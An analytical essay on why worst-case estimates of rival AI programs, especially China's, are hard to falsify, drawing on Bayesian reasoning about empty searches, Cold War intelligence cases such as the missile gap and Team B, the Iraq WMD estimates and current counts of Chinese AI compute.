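# Why worst-case estimates of rival AI programs are hard to falsify

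## What would it take to show that a worst-case estimate is wrong?

Governments and researchers who assess other countries' progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rarely have enough evidence for one confident answer. Many therefore make a worst-case estimate, which is a judgment of the most that a rival could have or do without contradicting the evidence. Most published estimates come from the United States and concern China. Chinese analysts studying American laboratories have the same problem, because those laboratories also keep some of their work secret.

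Worst-case estimates of rival AI programs are hard to falsify, meaning that few observations could show them to be wrong. They may still be true, since a rival may have a program that no outsider has found. But if no finding can contradict an estimate, people who rely on it have no way to discover that it is wrong.

### Estimates, plans and limits

A best estimate describes the most likely situation, and a worst-case estimate describes the worst one that remains possible. Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that American intelligence agencies produced both during the Cold War. Policymakers were supposed to decide whether the United States should prepare for the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one, but analysts sometimes made that decision for them by leaning towards the most plausible worst case. They thought this was prudent because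 an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the country to prepare more than it needed to.

Treating a worst case as likely because it is worth preparing for confuses an estimate with a plan. A government can sensibly prepare for a program that it thinks has a 5% chance of existing, just as a household insures against fire without expecting one. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, complained of people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. A sensible plan is not evidence for the estimate, and evidence can lower the estimate even if the plan remains sensible.

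A worst case also needs limits. Cook (2020), in *Minimizing worst case error*, gives the example of a program that computes the sine of a number with a worst-case error below 10⁻⁸. The guarantee holds only for inputs between 0 and 2π. Similarly, "the rival could have caught up" can't be tested until its author adds a date, a size and some account of the rival's resources. Garthoff describes how, without a fixed date, American estimates from 1946 to 1952 kept placing the Soviet capability for an attack one and a half to two years in the future.

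### Why a floor is easier to prove than a ceiling

The floor is the least capability that the evidence allows a rival to have, and the ceiling is the most. A single observation can prove a floor. One photograph of a missile on its launcher shows that the country has at least one missile. When a developer releases an AI model, outsiders can test it and show that the developer has at least that much capability.

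It is hard to prove an upper limit on a rival's AI program. One discovery would confirm the claim that the rival has a hidden data centre somewhere, but even a hundred empty sites would not refute it, because the data centre could be at a site no one has searched. Refuting the claim requires searching everywhere the data centre could be or showing that the rival lacks the materials to build it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on ways of enforcing international AI agreements, takes the second approach. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If the production figures are complete, no hidden cluster can contain more chips than that, but a million chips would still fill ten sites of 100,000.

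The wording of worst-case estimates also makes them hard to falsify. "Up to 500 launchers" is compatible with four launchers, so a low true number does not strictly contradict the estimate. Showing that the estimate is too high requires evidence that rules out the upper part of its range, and most such evidence consists of searches that found nothing.

### What a search that finds nothing can teach

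How much we can learn from a search that finds nothing depends on how good the search was. The American National Academies say that inspectors can gain confidence that there are no secret stocks of nuclear weapons only if they would be able to find evidence of any that existed. The detection probability, written *d*, measures this ability as the chance that monitoring would reveal a hidden program if one existed.

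Let *p* be the probability that an analyst gives to a hidden program before the search. *Absence of Evidence is Evidence of Absence* (2005), a short post on the mathematics, starts from four possible cases: the thing exists and the search finds evidence of it, it exists and the search misses it, it does not exist but the search raises a false alarm, or it does not exist and the search finds nothing. If there are no false alarms, only two of these cases end in silence. A program exists and escapes notice with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and there is no program with probability 1 − *p*. After the empty search, the probability of a hidden program is the share of the first case in the two together:

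*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose that *p* is 30%, and imagine 1,000 rivals in the same position, 300 of which have a hidden program. A search with a detection probability of 90% exposes 270 of these programs and misses 30. It also finds nothing in the 700 rivals without a program, so it finds nothing in 730 cases, and 30 of those, or about 4%, have a hidden program. A search with a detection probability of 20% misses 240 programs, so 240 of the 940 cases in which it finds nothing have a hidden program. That is about 26%, only slightly below the original 30%.

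The starting probability matters as well, as the same formula shows for three analysts who begin from different views.

| Search that finds nothing | Start at 10% | Start at 30% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, *d* = 90% | 1% | 4% | 29% |
| One search, *d* = 20% | 8% | 26% | 76% |
| Ten independent searches, *d* = 20% each | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| Any search, *d* = 0 | 10% | 30% | 80% |

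In the last row, the estimator assumes that the rival's concealment is perfect, which sets *d* to zero. The probability then stays at 30% however much anyone searches. This is mathematically possible, but a detection probability of zero is a strong claim about the world and needs its own evidence.

Some people go further and treat silence as a bad sign. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign, because it suggested a coordinated attack still to come. An essay also called *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* counters that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely. Saboteurs may well lie low for a time, but a lack of sabotage is still more likely if there are no saboteurs. In the formula, silence can leave *p* unchanged, but it can raise *p* only if a search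 is more likely to report a program when there is none than when there is one.

Evidence seldom proves one hypothesis and usually only makes it more or less probable, as Zlotnick observed in *A Theorem for Prediction*, an early attempt to apply probability mathematics to intelligence estimates. A worst-case estimate can therefore lose most of its probability without anyone refuting it outright.

### When many weak searches add up

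Several weak searches can together provide as much evidence as a strong one if they are independent. If each search has a 20% chance of detecting a hidden program, the program has an 80% chance of escaping one search but only about an 11% chance of escaping ten (0.8^10). Ten empty searches then lower the 30% to about 4%, almost as far as the single good search did.

Making the searches independent is the hard part. If all ten miss for the same reason, the last nine add nothing to the first, and the probability of a hidden program stays at 26%. In an intermediate case, there is an even chance that the rival has hidden its site in a way that defeats every available method. Then no number of searches can raise the combined detection probability above 50%, and the probability of a hidden program never falls below about 18%.

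Methods for finding secret data centres show both patterns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes inspections, satellite and infrared images, and information from the firms that supply data centres. It concedes that inspections would struggle with a site that is underwater or otherwise well hidden and has strong operational security. Satellites would probably miss such a site too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds two methods that fail for different reasons: human sources and analysis of the power grid. It estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, a load that might well show up on a grid. A state could avoid this by using its own generator, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much electricity, but an engineer could still reveal the site.

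The formula also needs a value for *d*, and nuclear monitoring is well ahead in providing one. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the organisation that watches for nuclear tests aims to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90% of the time. Secret nuclear facilities are harder to detect. International inspectors had failed to detect Iraq's clandestine weapons program, and Listner, Canty and colleagues took up the problem against that background in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* simply assumes a 50% chance of detection where the technologies for hiding and finding a weapons program are evenly matched.

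*How to Catch a GPU* calls it difficult to conceal a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would match the total performance of the site's chips), but does not rule one out with full confidence. There is not yet a public figure for how large an AI site could be and still escape notice, because that depends on what intelligence agencies can do with all their methods together, which the public cannot see. Two analysts can therefore look at the same empty search and arrive at 4% and 26% without either making an arithmetic error.

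### How new assumptions rescue an estimate

Popper defined a theory as falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation (*Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*). In a later lecture, *Science* (Popper, 1957), he contrasted Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, and the eclipse photographs of 1919 could have shown that it does not. But when Popper told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory, Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper did not think unfalsifiable theories were worthless or untrue, but he insisted that people agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation. An analyst making a worst-case estimate could do the same by writing down what evidence would lead them to lower it.

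A falsifiable claim can survive a failed prediction, because nobody tests it alone. The physicist Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, used the example of Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment found that it travels more slowly. But the prediction had come from a group of hypotheses, and the experiment showed only that at least one of them was false. W. V. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, went further and held that one can keep any statement by changing enough of the others. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, raised the practical question of whether an astronomer should give up the theory of gravity or distrust the telescope when a radio telescope shows planets where the theory says they cannot be. Intelligence analysts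 face the same choice. During the "missile gap" scare, when Washington feared that Moscow was far ahead in long-range missiles, the US Air Force took a long pause in Soviet tests as a sign that the missile worked and was already going into service, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy took it as a sign of unsolved problems.

So an estimate survives whenever its defenders answer each contrary finding with a new assumption about concealment. Some such assumptions are good science, and Popper's rule was that an added assumption is acceptable if it makes the theory easier to test. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Leverrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Worrall points out that this assumption gave astronomers something new to check, a rough mass and orbit, and they found Neptune. In *Looking Backward and Forward*, Wolf defended the American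 estimates of Iraq's weapons with assumptions that are harder to judge by this rule. He argued that if nobody found the weapons, the Iraqis might have destroyed them or moved them abroad, or the chemicals might have decayed. All of these are possible, but convoys and destruction sites leave traces, so someone who proposes a convoy should say where to look for it. An assumption that the weapons were hidden too well to find fails Popper's rule because it gives investigators nothing to look for.

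### The four escape routes of an AI estimate

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by running it on large amounts of text, images or other data while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Training a model and running the finished version for many users both take a great deal of computing power, or compute, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres.

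Developers with the same number of chips can build models of different capability, because they differ in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability they get from a given amount of compute. If one laboratory's methods are twice as efficient as another's, it can match the other with half the chips. A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's skills. Outsiders may not see a developer's best model, because the developer can use it inside its own organisation before releasing it or without ever releasing it, a practice called internal deployment.

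These facts supply four replies to an analyst who argues that a rival is behind.

1. If trade and production records show few chips, the rival may have smuggled in more, or scattered them over sites too small to notice.
2. If the chip count really is low, the rival may have undisclosed algorithms that get more out of each chip.
3. If the rival seems to have spent too little compute to train a strong model from scratch, it may have copied skills from foreign models by distillation.
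4. If its released models perform poorly, it may be keeping better ones for internal use.

All four suspicions are reasonable, but some are easier to test than others. Smuggled chips pass through dealers and draw electricity when they run. Distillation requires access to someone else's model, and its owner may have records of who used it. An unreleased model occupies chips and has users who know about it. A secret algorithm can be a few pages of text and may leave no outward trace until someone uses it.

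An estimate is also harder to disprove if any one of these assumptions is enough to support it than if it needs several. For illustration, suppose the four are independent and each has an even chance of being true. An estimate that needs all four has a probability of about 6%. If any one is enough, the probability is about 94%, and disproving one assumption lowers it only to about 88%.

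## Which past worst-case estimates did evidence overturn, and which survived it?

Historians can now check many of the alarming estimates that American intelligence analysts made during the Cold War and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Around 1960, the analysts greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, an error that satellite photographs corrected within a few years. In 1976, a group of outside experts called Team B made claims about Soviet weapons that were partly wrong and partly impossible to check. The Soviet biological weapons program was real, and larger than most Western analysts had believed. The weapons stockpiles that American analysts expected to find in Iraq did not exist.

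These cases differ mainly in what an outsider could count. Outsiders could count Soviet missile launchers in photographs, but they could not determine from photographs how accurate the missiles were, what Soviet leaders meant to do with them, or what scientists were growing inside a laboratory.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States. A few weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. By December American analysts thought the Soviet missile program might be a crash effort. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, describes how little evidence U.S. intelligence agencies had. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs,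 CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

The agencies then quantified the threat in a series of National Intelligence Estimates, joint assessments in which an agency can dissent in a footnote. The table shows their forecasts for two dates. The August 1960 figures for 1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | 1961: CIA or joint view | 1961: Air Force | Mid-1963: CIA or joint view | Mid-1963: Air Force |
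|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Launchers later found to have existed | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The Army and Navy came closest. In August 1960 they expected 50 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, and by June 1961 they thought there were only "a few". But better analysts may not be the reason. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and say these served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

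Part of the dispute was about which kind of estimate to make. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senators suspected that the CIA had changed its method to make the threat look smaller. In June 1961 the head of intelligence at the State Department was still asking for an estimate of the largest force the Soviet Union could have, alongside the probable one.

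#### What analysts could infer before the satellites

The first reason to doubt the estimates was the slow pace of test launches. In November 1958 a panel of outside scientists and officers, led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. It concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies dropped the idea that the Soviets were making a crash effort. Their forecasts still stayed high, because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and analysts assumed that a country would deploy the missile it was testing. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s, which were huge, needed elaborate support facilities, and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long.

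The search for launch sites also found little. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Four more were possible. American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so the shortage of confirmed sites was weak evidence against a large force. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, had a better argument. He calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Even with gaps in the photography, that much activity would have been much harder to miss than a launch site.

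The Air Force replied that the agencies were failing to collect the evidence. It had its own long list of suspected sites and had briefed the heads of the intelligence agencies on its case, but it had not shared the supporting data with the committee that reviewed the sites. The committee, whose chairman was an Air Force colonel, had to ask for a written version of the briefing. Later that year the Air Force raised its forecasts while most other agencies lowered theirs.

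#### Why a partial count was enough

In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose main targets included two suspected ICBM sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. In August, Corona, a secret satellite program, returned its first usable photographs. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. A mission in December gave the first satellite view of an ICBM site, and photographs from the summer of 1961 showed several complexes under construction.

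Other evidence besides Corona's helped settle the matter. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. Analysts also pieced together news of an explosion at Tyuratam in October 1960 that had killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces. From this and later test launches, they concluded that the Soviets were already working on a successor to the SS-6. This gave them a reason why there might be so few launchers, beyond the fact that they had found few.

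In September 1961 the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records their reasoning. The new sites were large, fixed and supplied by rail spurs. Their paired launch pads closely resembled a pair at the test range, so photographic interpreters knew what to look for. Yur'ya had eight launchers in various stages of construction. Building even one of these simpler complexes took about two years, so a site hidden by cloud on one satellite pass would still be there on many later ones.

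The agencies claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely, but this was enough to rule out a large force. Suppose, for illustration, that each complex holds eight launchers and has an even chance of lying in the part that analysts could see. A force of 200 launchers needs 25 complexes, and the chance that all of them lie in the unseen part is about one in 33 million. For a force of 48 launchers, which needs six complexes, the chance is one in 64. For a single complex, it is one in two. Partial coverage can therefore provide strong evidence against hundreds of launchers but only weak evidence against eight. The agencies allowed for this by including a few undetected working complexes in the top of their range.

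They also said in advance what would change their minds, as Popper wanted scientists to do. They thought the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, but only if a major construction program began within the next year. CIA and the other agencies believed they would detect such a program.

The Air Force still disagreed. It thought the Soviets had had about 50 launchers in mid-1961, because they were still firing the old missile, could have adapted the new type of pad to launch it, and had an aggressive foreign policy that indicated a substantial ICBM force. The other agencies replied that adapting the pads would have meant redesigning much of the equipment for moving, raising and fuelling the missile. Photographs could not test the argument about foreign policy. But they had left fewer places where the missiles could be, and even the Air Force, whose assumptions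 about Soviet intentions had not changed, had cut its figure for 1961 by more than half since June and its figure for 1963 from 550 to 250.

In *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA calls the earlier estimates reasonable although erroneous. This seems fair to the joint estimates, which rested on a plausible guess about the SS-6. But correcting them took four years from the first Soviet test and required a new kind of satellite and a well-placed spy. The evidence that overturned them also confirmed that the Soviets had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

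### The underestimates that followed

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts of Soviet weapons that secretaries of defense gave Congress in the 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed. He found that the forecasts were usually too low, often even at the top of their ranges. In two articles, he attacked the belief that US intelligence agencies always exaggerate, an impression the missile gap had left on many Americans. *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974) describes the opposing view that the United States invariably expected too many Soviet weapons, added a further margin for the worst case, and so drove the arms race.

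The agency's own historians largely agree. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concedes that forecasts in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. When the two countries agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of ICBM launchers, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 built or under construction, and the United States had 1,054.

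Counting also exposed this error. Analysts could see in photographs which launchers existed and which were under construction, so they knew roughly what the force would be in two years. A forecast for five or eight years ahead depended on decisions that Soviet leaders might not yet have made. For this reason, the September 1961 estimate gave no figure beyond mid-1963. Later forecasters looked further ahead and assumed that the Soviets would settle for a smaller force than they did.

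Wohlstetter's evidence therefore undermines the idea that a worst-case estimate must be too high, but it doesn't make any particular worst case more credible. An analyst who forecast too few Soviet missiles in 1965 has learned more about Soviet investment in missiles than about Soviet lasers or submarine detectors.

Wohlstetter also pointed out in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that people who spoke of an arms race seldom said what they were measuring. Spending, launchers, warheads, explosive energy and accuracy can move in different directions. In the mid-1970s the CIA alarmed many people in Washington by raising its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. The estimate rose mainly because the agency had concluded that Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had thought, and its count of tanks and missiles stayed much the same.

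### Team B

The revised spending figure and Wohlstetter's articles helped persuade the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, that the CIA needed a competitor. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let three groups of outside experts examine the agency's secret data. The name Team B now usually refers to the best known of these groups, which studied Soviet strategic aims under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team acknowledges that its members were deliberately chosen from people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

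#### A missing submarine detector

American submarines carrying nuclear missiles were the part of the arsenal most likely to survive a surprise attack, because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. Navies mostly hunt submarines by sound, but the Soviets were also spending heavily on other methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic field or surface wake. Every American estimate since 1971 had concluded that the Soviets would not be able to find the submarines on a useful scale.

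The Soviets had made a major funding commitment to research on non-acoustic detection in the mid-1960s, so Team B found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" hard to understand. It suggested that they might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems. A simpler explanation was that the research had failed to produce a working detector, and the absence of a detector should have made that explanation more likely.

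The team fairly complained that American analysts understood little about some of the technologies involved and that the Navy kept much of the relevant evidence to itself. If analysts were unlikely to spot a Soviet detector, their failure to find one was only weak evidence against its existence, but it still wasn't evidence that one existed. The team also recommended a full review by neutral scientists and declined to forecast how likely Soviet success was. It retreated to the safer claim that the probability was above zero, which no later observation could have contradicted.

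Later Soviet attack submarines carried external sensors for detecting wakes, but there is no public evidence that these let the Soviet navy track American missile submarines across the open ocean. Counting the sensors would not have revealed how well they worked.

#### The Backfire bomber

Team B's estimate for the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, was easier to check. The team wrote that it had good evidence that the Soviets would probably produce the aircraft in substantial numbers, with perhaps 500 finished by early 1984. The Soviets had about 235 in 1984.

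The larger dispute among the agencies was whether the bomber could reach the United States or was meant for targets in Europe and China. Most agencies thought it could fly about 2,800 nautical miles from its base and return without refuelling, while a new CIA analysis put the distance at 1,850 to 2,100. Team B considered this dispute largely irrelevant because all the Backfires seen so far had equipment for refuelling in the air. It admitted that there was evidence for a regional role, since the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, practised refuelling very little, flew mostly short missions and kept the bombers at bases that did not suit attacks on America. It answered that the Soviets could build more tankers and might want an aircraft that could do both jobs.

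Almost any pattern of training and basing is consistent with a bomber that can do both jobs. But the team also argued that 500 Backfires and a growing fleet of smaller Fencer bombers would be more aircraft than regional missions could explain. The Soviets ended up with fewer than half that many Backfires, which weakened the team's argument about the bomber's purpose but could not settle the question.

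The SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach Europe, used the same first two stages as the SS-16, which could reach the United States. Team B warned that the Soviets might hide spare third stages and use them to convert SS-20s into SS-16s in a crisis. Both missiles fitted the same covered launcher, so even a perfect count of launchers would not have shown which missile each one held.

#### Pipes's defence

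Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, argued that the agencies' real mistake was to assume that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. American scientists believed that nobody could win a nuclear war and that nuclear weapons were therefore useful only for deterrence, and analysts interpreted Soviet weapons accordingly. Pipes preferred to start from Soviet military writings, which treated nuclear weapons as a means of winning. He also argued that analysts could not describe capabilities without some view of intentions. He gave the example of a knife, which has the same technical capability whether a chef or a gang leader buys it, but not the same significance.

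Pipes was right that every estimate contains assumptions about the adversary's purpose, and that analysts should state them. The Soviet military did plan to gain the greatest possible advantage if war came. But military planners can prepare to win a war that their political leaders want to avoid, and the writings of Soviet generals were better evidence of the military's plans than of the leaders' wishes. Reading Soviet doctrine correctly also did not make the bomber forecast or the argument about submarine detection any sounder.

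In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Intelligence Committee judged outside review legitimate and found some of Team B's criticisms valid, especially on technical questions. It also found that the team represented only one segment of opinion and had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to the current ones. Criticism of old estimates can be useful, but it gives later readers fewer forecasts to check.

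Similar fears lasted into the 1980s in the form of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the Soviets might be able to destroy American missiles in their silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts that some intelligence projections gave the Soviets as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the middle of the decade. They had fewer than half that many. By then a single missile could carry up to ten warheads, so analysts could no longer tell the number of weapons by counting launchers. The danger to American silos also depended on the missiles' accuracy, which analysts had to infer from tests. In the mid-1980s, American agencies concluded that they had overestimated the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles.

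### A hidden program that was real

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty had no system of inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines, and used it to expand its weapons program.

In spring 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military microbiology laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government suspected an accident at the laboratory, but some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city. The researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked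 in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. This proof of an accident came thirteen years after the outbreak and required access to the city and to the victims' families.

The scale of the program became clear mainly through people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a large network of laboratories and factories. Ken Alibek, formerly second in command of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and described a program with tens of thousands of staff. American and British experts visited several of the sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them and had removed much of the evidence, but the visitors still left convinced that the program was for weapons.

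Satellites had photographed some of these buildings, but the images helped little because a fermentation tank that can grow anthrax looks like one that makes vaccines or pesticides, and a roof hides both. Production can start from a small quantity of bacteria, so analysts could believe in the threat without finding a large stockpile. Someone who claimed in 1985 that the Soviets were running a vast secret program would have been right, though critics could have called the evidence thin.

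This case is the best argument for keeping an alarming estimate without confirmation. It also shows that the number of people who know about a project is not enough to predict how soon outsiders will hear of it. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of potential informants, yet it operated for about 15 years before a senior insider defected. The Soviet Union restricted travel and punished disclosure severely, so a more open country would probably find it harder to keep such a secret.

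### Iraq

Iraq, too, had hidden real weapons programs. For four years after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, it denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons program. In 1995, United Nations inspectors challenged this with import records showing that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that. Iraq then admitted to the program. Like analysts of the Soviet Union, the inspectors could not see bacteria from the air, but they could compare Iraq's purchases with its hospitals' needs.

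Weapons inspectors left Iraq in 1998. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They judged that they were seeing only part of the effort, because Iraq was working so hard to conceal it. That suspicion was reasonable given Iraq's record, but it also gave them an explanation in advance for anything that inspectors failed to find.

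United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before the invasion in March 2003. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear program. Foreign intelligence agencies had recommended some of the sites. Finding nothing at a recommended site is stronger evidence against a hidden stockpile than finding nothing at a random one, because it means the agency's prediction failed. It should also reduce confidence in the agency's other information. American officials instead treated the lack of discoveries as a sign that Iraq was deceiving the inspectors.

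After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, could search the country and question its officials. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks and ended its nuclear program in 1991. The chemical shells that troops found dated from before the Gulf War. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that analysts had in effect shifted the burden of proof and required evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. The probability formula implies that even an analyst who was 80% confident at the start that Iraq had them should have become much less so after a thorough search.

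In Iraq, counting and defector testimony both had limits. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes, and American agencies had samples that they could measure to a fraction of a millimetre. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that they suited ordinary artillery rockets better. Nobody disputed the number of tubes, so counting them could not settle what they were for. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story. Pasechnik and Alibek had described a program that investigators could later visit. Curveball's account needed the same kind of independent check before anyone relied on it, but did not get one.

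### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers need specialised chips, buildings and electricity, all of which outsiders can try to count. A claim that a rival has millions of hidden chips can therefore be tested in much the same way as a claim about hundreds of hidden missile launchers. A secret training method is more like the research at Biopreparat, because outsiders may learn of it only when someone talks or the results appear.

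The missile estimates had this problem as well. In 1961 a count of ICBM launchers came close to measuring the threat, because each launcher held one missile with one warhead. By 1976 the same count left out the number of warheads, their accuracy and the purpose of the force, and the debate moved to those subjects. A count of AI chips is more like the 1976 launcher count, because it can put an upper limit on how much computing a rival does but doesn't measure how much capability the rival gets from it.

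## How well can outsiders count a rival's computing power?

Outsiders can estimate the number of AI chips inside China to within a factor of about two. They know much less about the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the chips that Chinese developers get in four ways, measured in H100-equivalents.

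| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends, so the true total would be near 4.8 million only if all four estimates were far too low. If their errors are independent, a 90% range would run from roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Worst-case estimates often grow this way because an analyst makes a cautious assumption about each part and then adds the parts together.

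### Legal imports

Legal chip imports are the easiest to count because the American sellers, Nvidia and AMD, publish their revenue. American export rules also help because they led Nvidia to design separate models for China, so analysts don't have to guess what share of those models went there. After the US government barred sales of the A100 to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, which have slower links between chips. After a tighter rule in October 2023, it designed the H20, which it sold in China until April 2025.

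The unit analysts choose can affect a count more than any chips they miss. *AI Chip Owners*, from the AI computing research institute Epoch AI, explains that analysts calculate H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has about 15% of an H100's speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, which helps it run finished models for users, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at that job. Counting each H20 as one H100 would add about 1.3 million to China's total. The lower figure is the better guide to how fast China can train new models.

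Legal imports could also grow quickly. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences for the H200, a much faster chip than the H20. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, which would add about a million H100-equivalents because an H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reports that shipments stalled while companies waited for regulators. If shipments resume, American officials will know how many chips they have licensed.

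### How memory limits domestic production

Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips. ChinaTalk estimates that it has made about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the newer 910Cs, together equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller companies account for another 200,000.

These conversions use the speeds that manufacturers advertise. On that basis, a 910C equals about 77% of an H100. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put the chip's real performance at 60% of an H100's. Using their figure would lower the domestic total by about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

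An outsider who distrusts reports of how many chips Huawei has made can check them against a part that Huawei needs. An AI chip works with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The 910C needs eight stacks. Some assembled packages fail, and the share that work is the packaging yield. The number of finished chips is therefore:

memory stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

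Suppose Huawei gets 2 million memory stacks in a year. It could then assemble 250,000 packages. If 80% of them work, it would have 200,000 working packages, equivalent to about 154,000 H100s. Better processor factories would not raise that number, because the extra processors would have no memory.

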